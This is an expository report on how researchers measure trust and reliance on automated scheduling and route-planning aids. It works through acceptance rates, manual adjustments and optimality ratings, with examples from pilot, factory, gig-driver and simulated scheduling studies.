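# Measuring trust and reliance on automated planning aids: accepted schedules, manual adjustments and ratings of plan optimality

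## Planning aids, trust and reliance

An automated planning aid is software that proposes a schedule, route or task plan and leaves the decision to a person. It may suggest the order of the day's jobs to a factory supervisor, or a new destination to an airline dispatcher whose flight can no longer reach its airport. The person can approve the proposal, change it, or set it aside and plan by hand. People sometimes accept a poor plan and sometimes make a good one worse. Researchers measure trust and reliance by observing what people do with the aid's proposals and asking them how good the proposals are. Much of the experimental work predates today's AI systems, so it is weak evidence about what current planning aids can do, though it is still good evidence about the measures.

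### From tasks to a suggested schedule

A planning aid takes in tasks, the resources available for them, and constraints. Constraints are conditions a schedule must meet, such as running only one job at a time on a machine or giving an aircraft a long enough runway. A schedule is feasible if it meets all the stated constraints. Usually many schedules are feasible, so the aid also needs a formula for scoring them, called the objective function. It searches for a feasible schedule with a good score and shows this suggested schedule to the person who decides.

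*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation in which twelve airline pilots used a NASA planner for emergency diversions. Each pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. For each aircraft, the planner evaluated the runways within 200 nautical miles, estimated their risk from weather, terrain, runway length, crosswind and the state of the aircraft, and recommended the runway with the lowest risk. The pilot could follow the recommendation, check the weather broadcasts and charts behind it, or request an estimate for any other airport. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand wanted to choose how much weight the planner gave to crosswinds, approach weather or airport facilities. In effect, they were asking for a different objective function, which more searching could not provide.

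A small example illustrates the terms. One machine has three jobs to run. Job A takes 2 hours and has weight 1, job B takes 1 hour and has weight 3, and job C takes 3 hours and has weight 2. The weight is the penalty for each hour spent waiting for that job to finish. The objective function multiplies each job's weight by its finishing hour and adds up the results, and a lower score is better. If the machine runs B, then C, then A, which is one of six possible orders, the jobs finish at hours 1, 4 and 6, and the score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 17.

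| Order | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes | Score | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 6 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 0% |
| B-A-C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 5.9% |
| A-B-C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 35.3% |
| C-B-A | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 41.2% |
| C-A-B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 29 | 70.6% |
| A-C-B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 76.5% |

The optimal schedule is the feasible one with the best score, here B-C-A. The optimality gap is how much worse a schedule scores than the optimal one, as a percentage of the optimal score. For B-A-C it is (18 − 17) / 17, or 5.9%.

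For one machine and this objective function, the best order can be found without trying them all. Skutella, in *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*, states a rule that goes back to Smith in 1956, under which jobs run in descending order of weight divided by duration. The ratios are 3 for B, about 0.67 for C and 0.5 for A, so the jobs run in the order B-C-A. The rule works because swapping two neighbouring jobs that are out of ratio order improves the score. In B-A-C, for example, moving C ahead of A makes A finish three hours later, which adds 3 points, but makes C finish two hours earlier, which saves 4. Problems with several machines, deadlines and breaks seldom have such a shortcut, and the number of possible orders grows fast, reaching 3,628,800 for ten jobs on one machine. An aid may then have to stop at a good schedule without proof that it is the best.

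Which schedule is optimal also depends on the constraints entered into the aid. Suppose the customer for job A is coming at hour 3. If that deadline is included, B-C-A is no longer feasible, because A finishes at hour 6, and B-A-C becomes the optimal schedule with a gap of zero. If the supervisor knows about the customer but nobody has entered the deadline, the supervisor is right to swap A and C, even though the software records a loss of 5.9%.

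### Trust as an attitude

Whether the supervisor approves a schedule depends partly on what they think of the aid. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose account of trust much later work builds on, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control take the place of trust. A participant in an experiment who can work out all six orders in the table has no need to trust the aid that suggests B-C-A, so their approval reflects their own arithmetic.

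Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid, such as that its last five schedules ran smoothly, shape the attitude. The attitude shapes an intention to rely on the aid, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the person's confidence in their own planning also influence the intention, and lack of time can stop the person from acting on it. Researchers who treat the behaviour itself as trust therefore risk attributing the effects of haste or overload to trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk.

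According to Lee and See, trust can rest on an agent's performance, its process or its purpose. Someone who has watched fifty of a planning aid's schedules run well can trust it for its performance. Someone who learns on the first day that the aid ranks jobs by weight divided by duration, and finds that sensible, can trust it for its process. Purpose is what the designers built the aid to do. A ward manager whose main worry is that patients keep seeing the same nurse may distrust a rostering aid designed to cut overtime, even after a long run of well-scored rosters.

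Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also consider how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and whether it applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If an aid sequences routine jobs well but handles breakdowns badly, planners should trust it more for the routine jobs, and a single overall trust rating would not show that difference. Their examples of poorly matched trust include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. With planning aids, overreliance means accepting poor proposals, and underreliance means rejecting good ones or making them worse with changes.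 Appropriate reliance avoids both errors, and measuring it requires knowing how good each proposal was.

Use and trust also feed each other. People who distrust an automatic controller leave it off, and so see little that could change their minds. The loop is looser with a planning aid, because a person can read a suggested schedule without adopting it, though they learn how it turns out only by running it. Gao and Lee modelled the process with equations that Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out. Leaving random noise aside, trust after the nth experience is

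T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

where B(n) is the person's current belief about the automation's capability and s is the weight of the new evidence. With s at 0.2, trust at 0.5 and a belief of 1 after an excellent schedule, trust rises only to 0.6. Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form, and the preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. If the model is roughly right, a trust rating that someone gives after one schedule carries traces of all the earlier ones. It also allows for people who trust the aid a good deal and still plan by hand, because they trust themselves more.

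### Reliance as behaviour

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid's proposal determine what happens. People can trust an aid without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A supervisor with three jobs and an aid that needs twenty fields of data will probably order the jobs by hand, even if they trust the aid. People may also rely on a system they distrust when they are overloaded or poorly trained, according to Kohn and colleagues. For example, a supervisor who thinks little of the aid may still approve B-C-A because the phone is ringing and a machine is standing idle.

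Trust and reliance also diverged in the NASA experiment, but less sharply. Pilots saw the planner's recommendation alone, with the estimated chance of a successful landing, or with that estimate and the reasons for it. They rated their trust higher when the display included more explanation. Agreement with the recommendations ranged from 73% to 95%. Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement also rose with transparency, but their test found no significant effect. The experiment had twelve pilots, many of whom agreed every time, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

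Trust and reliance can also recover at different speeds. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator whose automation sometimes swerved into the next lane. Trust fell at once and recovered gradually after the fault ended, whereas the drivers' monitoring rose when the fault began and fell as soon as it ended.

That study counts it as reliance when people use the automation and monitor it less, but the word has several other meanings in the literature. In work on process control, it often means the fraction of time that operators have the automation engaged, a definition that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues take from Lee and Moray. In research on alarms, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) measures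 both as percentages. If the aid flags 40 bags and the screener rejects 36 of them, compliance is 90%. If it clears 160 bags and the screener passes 152 of them, reliance is 95%. Some researchers prefer these terms because, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) explains, they describe observable behaviour without implying that trust causes it.

In the terms used by alarm researchers, approving a suggested schedule would be closer to compliance than to reliance. But that distinction depends on contrasting an alarm with silence, so it is of little use for a planning aid, which normally produces a proposal every time. From here on, this report uses "reliance" to mean letting a suggested schedule determine what happens, and "compliance" to mean following a prompt or an alarm. It calls time spent with automation switched on by that full phrase.

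### Why a schedule is hard to judge

Studies of planning aids use three main measures. The acceptance rate is the share of suggested schedules that people approve without change. A manual adjustment is a change to a suggested schedule that the person makes or asks the aid to make. Perceived optimality is a person's rating of how close a schedule is to the best possible one. This rating is about a particular schedule, whereas a trust questionnaire combines ratings of several statements about the aid into one score.

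These measures are harder to interpret than a screener's response to a baggage alarm. The screener either agrees with the aid or does not, and someone can open the bag to check whether it contains a knife. A schedule has many parts, and a person can keep some and change others. Suppose the aid suggests B-C-A and the supervisor runs B-A-C. The acceptance rate counts this as a rejection. However, one of the three jobs kept its position, and two of the three pairwise orderings survived, since B still comes before both A and C. The supervisor's schedule also scores 5.9% worse on the objective function. All four results correctly describe the same small edit, so a researcher who reports only one is choosing a definition of partial reliance.

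Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, studied a tool that recommends remedies to power-grid operators. They had trouble establishing a ground truth because there is more than one way to plan for a failure. They instead scored the operators on time taken, how much they changed in the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its operating limits. Such scores can rank two plans but don't measure how far the better one is from the best possible plan.

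The operator has the same difficulty and usually less time. An operator can quickly check that B-C-A is feasible and recompute its score of 17, but to know that 17 is the best score, they must compare it with the five other schedules, which the aid has not shown, or know Smith's rule. The NASA pilots seem to have been aware of this difference. When the planner displayed a low risk, they explored other airports for 37% to 38% of the aircraft; when it displayed a high risk, they did so for 76% to 78%, although the recommended runway was the best that the algorithm could find. Checks on the data behind the recommendation rose much less, from 28–34% to 41–44%, and that difference was not statistically significant. Sadler and colleagues offer the post hoc hypothesis that the pilots believed the risk estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best alternative. In the interview afterwards,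 one pilot suggested improving the planner by having it use what was effectively its existing method.

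## Accepting a suggested schedule without change

The acceptance rate is easy to collect because planning software can log each click of an "approve" button. If a supervisor approves 15 of 20 suggested schedules unchanged, the rate is 75%. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a suggestion and what counts as approval. Even with agreed definitions, the rate does not distinguish people who studied a schedule before approving it from people who never looked at it.

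### One log, several rates

Suppose an aid suggests a schedule on each of ten mornings, and each schedule assigns five jobs to machines and times. A supervisor approves five schedules unchanged. They edit three others before approving them, changing one assignment in each of two schedules and two assignments in the third. They never respond to the remaining two.

The crew then runs the three edited schedules as edited and four of the five approved schedules without change. During the fifth, a machine jams and the crew changes two assignments. On one of the unanswered mornings, the supervisor copies the aid's schedule onto a whiteboard without pressing anything, and the crew runs all of it. On the other, two of the five jobs happen to run as the aid suggested.

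| What the researcher counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules approved unchanged, out of all suggested | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Schedules approved unchanged, out of those answered | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Schedules approved unchanged or left unanswered, out of all suggested | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Schedules run unchanged, out of all suggested | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Assignments approved unchanged, out of all suggested | 36 of 50 | 72% |
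| Assignments approved unchanged, out of those answered | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Assignments run unchanged, out of all suggested | 41 of 50 | 82% |

Much of the variation in acceptance rates comes from the unit of measurement. When a single edit counts as rejecting the whole schedule, the acceptance rate tends to fall as schedules get longer. If a person keeps each assignment with probability p, independently of the others, they leave a schedule of n assignments unchanged with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.9, that is 59% for five assignments and 12% for twenty. A ward manager who alters one shift in a hundred on average would leave a roster of 300 shifts unchanged only 5% of the time. Real edits are not independent, since moving one job often forces another to move, but comparing whole-schedule rates is still risky when the schedules differ greatly in length.

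Counting assignments avoids that problem but creates others. Assignments in the same schedule tend to be accepted or changed together, so 50 assignments from ten mornings are much weaker evidence than 50 separate decisions. Researchers also have to choose between counting positions and counting pairwise orderings, which can give different results. For example, moving the last of five jobs to the front changes all five positions but only four of the ten orderings.

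An unanswered proposal may mean that the supervisor read the schedule and disliked it, or was off sick. If the aid's schedule takes effect unless someone objects, silence has the same result as approval, so the 70% rate makes sense. If nothing happens without approval, 50% is the better figure. Leaving out unanswered proposals gives 62.5%, which is too high if people ignore the proposals they like least.

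Approving a schedule also differs from carrying it out. The two 50% rates in the table cover different mornings, because the crew changed one approved schedule and ran one that nobody had approved. The button press is the better record of the supervisor's decision. Jammed machines and late deliveries also affect what the crew runs, so a departure from the schedule may have nothing to do with the aid.

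Many aids also let people change the inputs and ask again. If the supervisor blocks out Tuesday afternoon, gets a new schedule and approves it, one researcher may count two proposals and one approval, and another may count a single request that ended in approval. The first gets an acceptance rate of 50% and the second gets 100%.

### Why people approve a schedule unchanged

The supervisor who approves B-C-A in the three-job example may have any of several reasons. They may agree with the order because they worked out the scores or already had the same order in mind. They may defer to the aid, accepting the order without checking it even though they could. They may be unable to check it, because nobody has told them the objective function or because the schedule has 300 entries instead of three. They may think that checking or editing isn't worth the effort. Or it may be the ninth request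 of the day, and they press "approve" to make the requests stop.

Of the reasons for accepting a schedule unchanged, deferring to the aid is the closest to trust. A supervisor who checks every schedule does not need to trust the aid, and one who cannot check may approve a schedule because there would otherwise be no plan.

The effort of checking is harder to separate from trust. Suppose checking takes ten minutes, one schedule in twenty contains a mistake, and finding a mistake saves an hour. Checking then saves an average of three minutes but takes ten, so a sensible supervisor approves the schedule without reading it. Trust affects this decision through the supervisor's belief about how often the aid makes mistakes. A supervisor who expects a mistake in one schedule in four expects checking to save fifteen minutes on average, and so should check. But two supervisors with the same belief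 will also behave differently if one has more free time.

Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor an automated system too little and make errors as a result. However, *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) cites Moray's argument that looking away from the automation can be a reasonable strategy when people have several things to watch.

Editing a schedule takes effort. If moving one job means re-entering four others, a supervisor may notice a small flaw and leave it. The log then records an acceptance, even though the supervisor checked the schedule and disagreed with it.

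### Data that separate the reasons

Approval times can rule out a full check when someone approves 40 assignments in two seconds. A long pause doesn't establish that the supervisor checked the schedule, since they may have been on the phone. Records of what people opened give more specific evidence of checking. The NASA pilots, for example, explored other airports about twice as often when the automated planner displayed a high risk, which suggests that they were choosing when a check was worthwhile. However, these records can miss a check, because an experienced scheduler can review a short schedule at a glance without opening anything.

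Researchers can also vary how much effort it takes to check a schedule. If people start to reject bad schedules when the relevant evidence is one click closer, they approved the earlier ones partly because checking took more effort. If people open evidence that plainly contradicts the schedule and still approve it, deference is a better explanation than effort.

A more direct test is to plant errors that a person who looked would notice, then count how many people accept the faulty proposals. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* reports an online experiment of this kind, in which 90 people each made 19 route choices. Every map showed an initial route, an alternative that participants believed an AI system had recommended, and a warning label for a disruption such as an accident. In 15 tasks, the disruption was on the initial route, so the alternative was faster. In the other four, the disruption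 was not on the initial route, and the participant should have kept that route.

Participants followed 80.1% of the correct recommendations and 46.1% of the incorrect ones. The pooled acceptance rate across all 19 tasks, about 73%, does not show how often they followed incorrect advice. Their self-reports did not show this either, since 87.8% said afterwards that they had not trusted the AI blindly.

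Half of the participants also saw a short explanation, which named the disruption and gave a reason for switching routes. The explanations made them worse at spotting incorrect recommendations. The median participant followed one of the four incorrect recommendations without explanations and two of the four with them. Both groups had the same map, so both were equally able to check. The text may have drawn attention away from the disruption's location, or any stated reason may have been enough to reassure participants, but the experiment did not measure attention. Participants were also unpaid, received no feedback and lost nothing by picking a slow route, so some of their mistakes may reflect lack of effort more than trust.

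A planted error shows only whether people check for that kind of error. A supervisor may notice two jobs scheduled on one machine at the same time but miss that a feasible job order scores 35% worse than the best one. People who catch a planted error also learn that the aid makes mistakes, which can lower the trust the researcher is trying to measure.

### Understanding the schedule or the algorithm

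If people approve schedules because the schedules are hard to check, a more understandable aid should help. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, studied which kind of understanding matters in manufacturing. A common proposal in that field is to let the machine build the production schedule and leave people only the rescheduling. This is risky because even experts who know a machine's limits sometimes adopt its proposals without questioning them.

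Cegarra and Hoc distinguish between the comprehensibility of a scheduling algorithm and that of its result. The result is comprehensible if the schedule appears in the form a human scheduler expects. The algorithm is comprehensible if its complexity does not hide important constraints. In the three-job example, a chart showing B, C and A from left to right in running order would make the result easier to understand. Telling the supervisor that the aid ranks jobs by weight divided by duration would do the same for the algorithm.

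People needed a comprehensible result to achieve good production performance. A comprehensible result also limited complacency, which the researchers linked to the quality of people's rescheduling. A comprehensible algorithm, however, led to poor performance because understanding it took people too much effort.

In the route experiment, participants who read the reasons behind a recommendation also caught fewer errors than those who had only the map. In both cases, information about how the aid reached its proposal helped less than a clear view of the proposal itself. Understanding an algorithm may take less effort now than in 2008, because a current aid could answer a scheduler's questions in plain language, so that part of the result may no longer hold.

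The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish a person who understands a good schedule from one who ignores a bad schedule, because both leave the schedule unchanged. Cegarra and Hoc's approach also avoids this problem. When conditions change and the schedule needs repair, how well a person repairs it can show whether they understood it.

### Seven days of recommended driving hours

Participants in laboratory studies usually risk little by accepting a schedule. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied people whose earnings depended on the schedule. They built a recommendation tool for gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash and choose their own hours. Drivers entered when they were free and either the most hours they wanted to work or the least they wanted to earn.

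The tool estimated the earnings for each hour of the week from what drivers in the same city and on the same platforms had made in August 2023. For a driver who set a maximum number of hours, it then solved

maximise Σ e × x

where e is the estimated earnings for an hour and x is 1 if the tool recommends that hour and 0 if it does not. If the only limit is 20 hours a week, the solution is simply the 20 best-paid hours when the driver is free. For a driver with an earnings target, the tool looked for the fewest hours that would reach it. Drivers could change their entries until they were satisfied with the schedule, so an acceptance rate for the final version would have been high almost by design.

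In autumn 2023, 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston started the trial, and 33 completed all seven days of use. Each driver saw one of four displays, all of which included estimates for individual hours:

- The first display added the average estimated earnings for the week.
- The second replaced the weekly figure with an average for each day.
- The third gave ranges for the week and for each hour, with a pessimistic figure at the 10th percentile of past earnings and an optimistic one at the 90th.
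- The fourth gave the same ranges in hedged wording, so that the estimate described what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average, instead of what "you will earn".

Each day, drivers received their recommended hours by email 30 minutes before they were due to become available. A survey at the end of that period asked how often they had followed the schedule, with four possible answers: not at all, for one hour, for two or three hours, or for four or more hours. These answers cannot give an acceptance rate because they don't include the number of hours recommended. A driver who worked both of two recommended hours gives the same answer as one who worked two out of ten. A driver who always works on Friday evenings can also report following the schedule even if it didn't change when they worked.

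Some drivers may have misunderstood the recommendations they were following. Two of the seven interviewed drivers had not noticed at first that the tool recommended only some of their available hours. Chen and colleagues evidently had some record of the hours each driver worked, because they compared actual with estimated earnings for those hours. The share of recommended hours that a driver worked would be a better measure than the survey answer.

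The main statistical models use another variable, which the researchers call reliance, though it is closer to continued use. It is 1 if the driver intended to rely on the tool at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. It is 0 if they intended to rely on it less, paused, or did not complete that survey. A driver could therefore score 1 without following any recommendation. Drivers also had a financial reason to continue, since each daily survey paid $2 and completing the study paid a $20 bonus.

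Drivers rated their trust on five-point scales. Before using the tool, they rated five statements, including one that its recommended times were as good as an experienced driver's advice. In the daily survey, they rated whether the schedule was easy to follow, whether it gave all the information they needed to decide when to drive, and whether they had followed it when unsure. The last item asks about following the schedule, so any correlation between daily trust and following the schedule is partly built into the measure. After the last day, drivers rated five more statements, including whether the schedule had been misleading or had harmed their earnings.

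The tool's estimates seemed reasonable to most drivers. They felt that their earnings roughly matched the estimate on 49% of days, exceeded it on 23% and fell short on 28%. In this trial, whether drivers kept using the tool depended more on how they felt their earnings compared with the estimate than on how much they said they trusted the tool. When they felt that they had earned at least the estimated amount, they were about 21 percentage points more likely to count as continuing users, at a given level of trust. An extra point of trust added only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

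The four displays also separated trust from continued use.

| Display | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Continued use (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are model estimates for drivers who did not feel they had earned as much as the tool estimated, so they are useful for comparing displays but are not overall averages. Before drivers had used the tool, ranges produced significantly more trust than the weekly average. The daily averages and the hedged ranges had the lowest daily trust and the highest continued use. By the end of the trial, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

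The differences in continued use are weak evidence. Continued use was higher with the daily averages and the hedged ranges than with the weekly average (p = 0.037 and 0.041), but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons between displays. Chen and colleagues point out that drivers who disliked the weekly average or the plain ranges may have left instead of reporting low trust, which would raise the average trust of those who remained. But dropout cannot explain the whole pattern, because these two displays already had higher trust on the first day, when few drivers had left.

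In the interviews, drivers described following the schedule selectively. One tried to follow it exactly on weekdays but not at weekends. Another stopped on what felt like a slow day, and a third ignored it for hours when he thought the tool was underestimating his earnings. A weekly acceptance rate would average over these decisions and omit the reasons for them.

### Repeated requests and annoyance

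The gig drivers received one schedule a day, but some systems prompt users about the same plan repeatedly. *Annoyance Modeling in Cooperative Personnel Scheduling* (Attig, Varga and colleagues, 2026) examines an aid that coordinates employees' access to shared machines. Employees first enter their jobs and preferred times. Over several rounds, the aid then proposes other times for particular jobs, for example when electricity is cheaper. Employees accept or reject each new time, and the aid uses their replies to improve the schedule.

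The study is a simulation with no human participants. Twelve simulated employees have four jobs each and share two machines over five days, with availability based on a Dutch survey of how people use their time. They accept a new time if they are available and reject it if they are not. Every request adds to their annoyance. In one version of the model, annoyance equals the number of requests. In the other,

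annoyance = 0.5 × accepted requests + 2 × rejected requests

because a request for an impossible time may suggest to employees that the system has misunderstood them. Once annoyance exceeds an employee's personal threshold, the employee rejects every further request. The thresholds range from 3 to 6 in a less tolerant group and from 5 to 8 in a more tolerant one.

For example, an employee with an annoyance threshold of 5 receives ten requests, six of which suit them (the first, second, fourth, sixth, eighth and ninth). Under the weighted formula, annoyance after five replies is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5, so the employee rejects the remaining five. The acceptance rate is 60% for the first five requests and 30% for all ten. If annoyance is just the number of requests, the employee rejects every request after the sixth, and the overall rate is 40%.

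These simulated employees' only attitude towards the aid is annoyance, and their availability never changes. A researcher who took refusals as a sign of distrust would still conclude that trust had fallen sharply halfway through. Acceptance is also hard to interpret as trust, because an employee who accepts a new time is only reporting that they are free.

The simulation assumes that annoyed people refuse, which is plausible when accepting means coming in at a different time. But when an aid presents a finished schedule with an "approve" button, approving is the quickest way to end the exchange, so annoyance may raise the acceptance rate instead. Attig and colleagues expect annoyance to lead to careless answers as well as disengagement, and call for studies with real users. Such studies could compare replies to early and late requests of similar quality and include a poor schedule near the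 end of a session. If people reject poor schedules early on but approve one late, tiredness is a likely reason.

Attig and colleagues, who mainly wanted to design a better system, compared an aid that sends a limited number of requests per round with one that weighs the expected savings from each request against the annoyance it would cause. Both send a request only if the estimated probability that the employee will accept it reaches a set minimum. Across 45,360 simulation runs, the best minimum was 0.7 when annoyance was a simple count and 0.8 when rejected requests counted more. When the researchers set the minimum too low, at 0.4, the aid that took annoyance into account had 10.4% lower costs than the other for the less tolerant group and 8.6% lower for the more tolerant one.

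That minimum probability also directly affects the acceptance rate. If the estimates are accurate and employees answer truthfully, they will accept at least 80% of requests on average when the minimum is 0.8, but possibly as few as 40% when it is 0.4. The same employees could therefore appear to trust one version of the aid much more than another, only because that version makes fewer requests they would refuse.

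## Telling influence apart from agreement

A person who accepts a suggested schedule may have already planned to run it. If the supervisor in the three-job example had written B-C-A on the whiteboard before opening the software, the log would still record an acceptance, even though the aid had not changed the supervisor's plan.

Acceptance rates from real workplaces have the same ambiguity. The magazine Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI route-planning aid, in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Flyways sent its suggestions while dispatchers were still planning a route, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they would have made some of the accepted changes anyway. It also doesn't show whether some rejected suggestions prompted them to look again and find a different improvement.

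Researchers who study predictions measure agreement with an algorithm separately from the algorithm's influence. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) defines the agreement fraction as the share of cases in which a person's prediction matches the algorithm's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their prediction. If someone makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, initially agrees with the algorithm on 70 and switches on 6 of the other 30, their agreement fraction is 76% and their switch fraction is 20%. Someone who initially agrees on 40 and switches on 36 of the other 60 has the same agreement fraction but a switch fraction of 60%.

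A suggestion can also shape a plan that the person regards as their own. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, had 88 students guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Half the students made each guess before seeing an earlier participant's. The other half saw the earlier participant's guess first and had to say what they would have guessed without it. The median distance between the two guesses was 55 years in the first group and 20 years in the second. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a value that someone has already seen.

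The students also seem to have taken the resulting agreement as evidence. In another of the experiments, those who saw the other person's guess before making their own gave it a 53% chance of being roughly right, while those who had already guessed gave it 48%, even though both groups had the same information by then. Dates are much simpler than schedules, and the advice came from another student. Still, the result is a good reason for researchers to collect people's own plans before showing them the aid's suggestion, or to collect plans from other people, rather than asking afterwards what they would have planned alone.

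### A group that plans without suggestions

To estimate how often people would match the aid's suggestions without seeing them, a researcher can randomly assign participants to two groups, give both the same planning problems, and show the suggestions to only one group. The aid still computes a suggestion for every problem, so the researcher can count how often each group's final plans match it. If 80% of plans match in the group that saw the suggestions and 60% match in the control group, the suggestions raised the rate by 20 percentage points, and most of the matches would have occurred anyway.

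A workplace can do something similar by withholding suggestions on randomly chosen days. However, on those days people may still use what they learned from earlier suggestions, which would make the comparison less clean.

Comparison with a control group shows the average effect of an aid's suggestions, but not which people changed their plans. Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If suggestions move 20 people in every 100 towards the aid's plan and another 20 away from it, the people who saw suggestions will match the aid as often as the control group does.

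### Thirty pilots and a poor route

The most detailed experiment of this kind on a planning aid is more than thirty years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute four flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They thought aloud as they worked, and each used one of three versions of the aid:

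- In the sketching version, pilots built routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next on a map. The computer filled in the fuel use, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- The request version added a search tool. Pilots could set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had the same tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. By default, this route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

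Ten pilots used each version. The researchers told the pilots using the automatic version that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

| Flight | Choice counted | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The aid's northern route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A route north of the storm, as the aid suggested | At most 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
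| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The aid's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A route north of the storm, as the aid suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer chose its exact route, which only two of the ten sketchers found for themselves. A researcher who recorded only the direction would miss this evidence of the aid's influence. Six sketchers stayed farther from the storm. To draw the route, they had to zoom in on a point where a possible next leg passed close to the forecast storm, and this led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and decided it was fine.

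Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable, so in that case the aid influenced the pilots without leading them into an error. On the flight from Oakland, its influence helped. Four sketchers went south into headwinds. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map.

The flight from Cheyenne was the main test because the researchers had chosen weather that would make the aid suggest a poor route. The aid treated forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, although a safer route was available to the west. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route.

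The pilots in the automatic group did not accept the aid's suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the request group. Several of those who ended up with the poor route had plotted the western one, seen moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the aid's suggestion without checking the weather around it as closely. These pilots would have looked careful in a log of what they opened. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label for this behaviour because it does not explain how the display and the weather led pilots to the decision.

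In debriefing, the researchers asked the pilots to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including any they had not explored. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the same experiment, that the four pilots in the automatic group concluded that the route they had chosen was very poor, so their acceptance evidently didn't reflect a settled preference for it.

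The comparison between groups is less conclusive. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The counts were four pilots and one, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.30, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The evidence that the aid changed pilots' choices is much stronger for the flight from Portland (p < 0.004) and somewhat stronger for the one from Oakland (p < 0.044). In the progress report, none of the first nine pilots in the request group chose the poor route on the Cheyenne flight, but in the final paper three of ten did. One extra pilot cannot account for that difference, so the researchers may have changed what they counted.

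The control group matters because people also make bad plans without an aid, so some of the bad plans they accept from one are plans they would have made themselves. The sketcher who chose the poor route picked one leg at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another sketcher's route went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

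On the flight to New Orleans, seven of the ten pilots with the automatic version took the northern route the aid suggested. This 70% acceptance rate can't all be attributed to reliance on the aid, because half of the pilots who sketched their own routes also went north. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but some pilots thought this was worthwhile to stay clear of a storm moving north-east.

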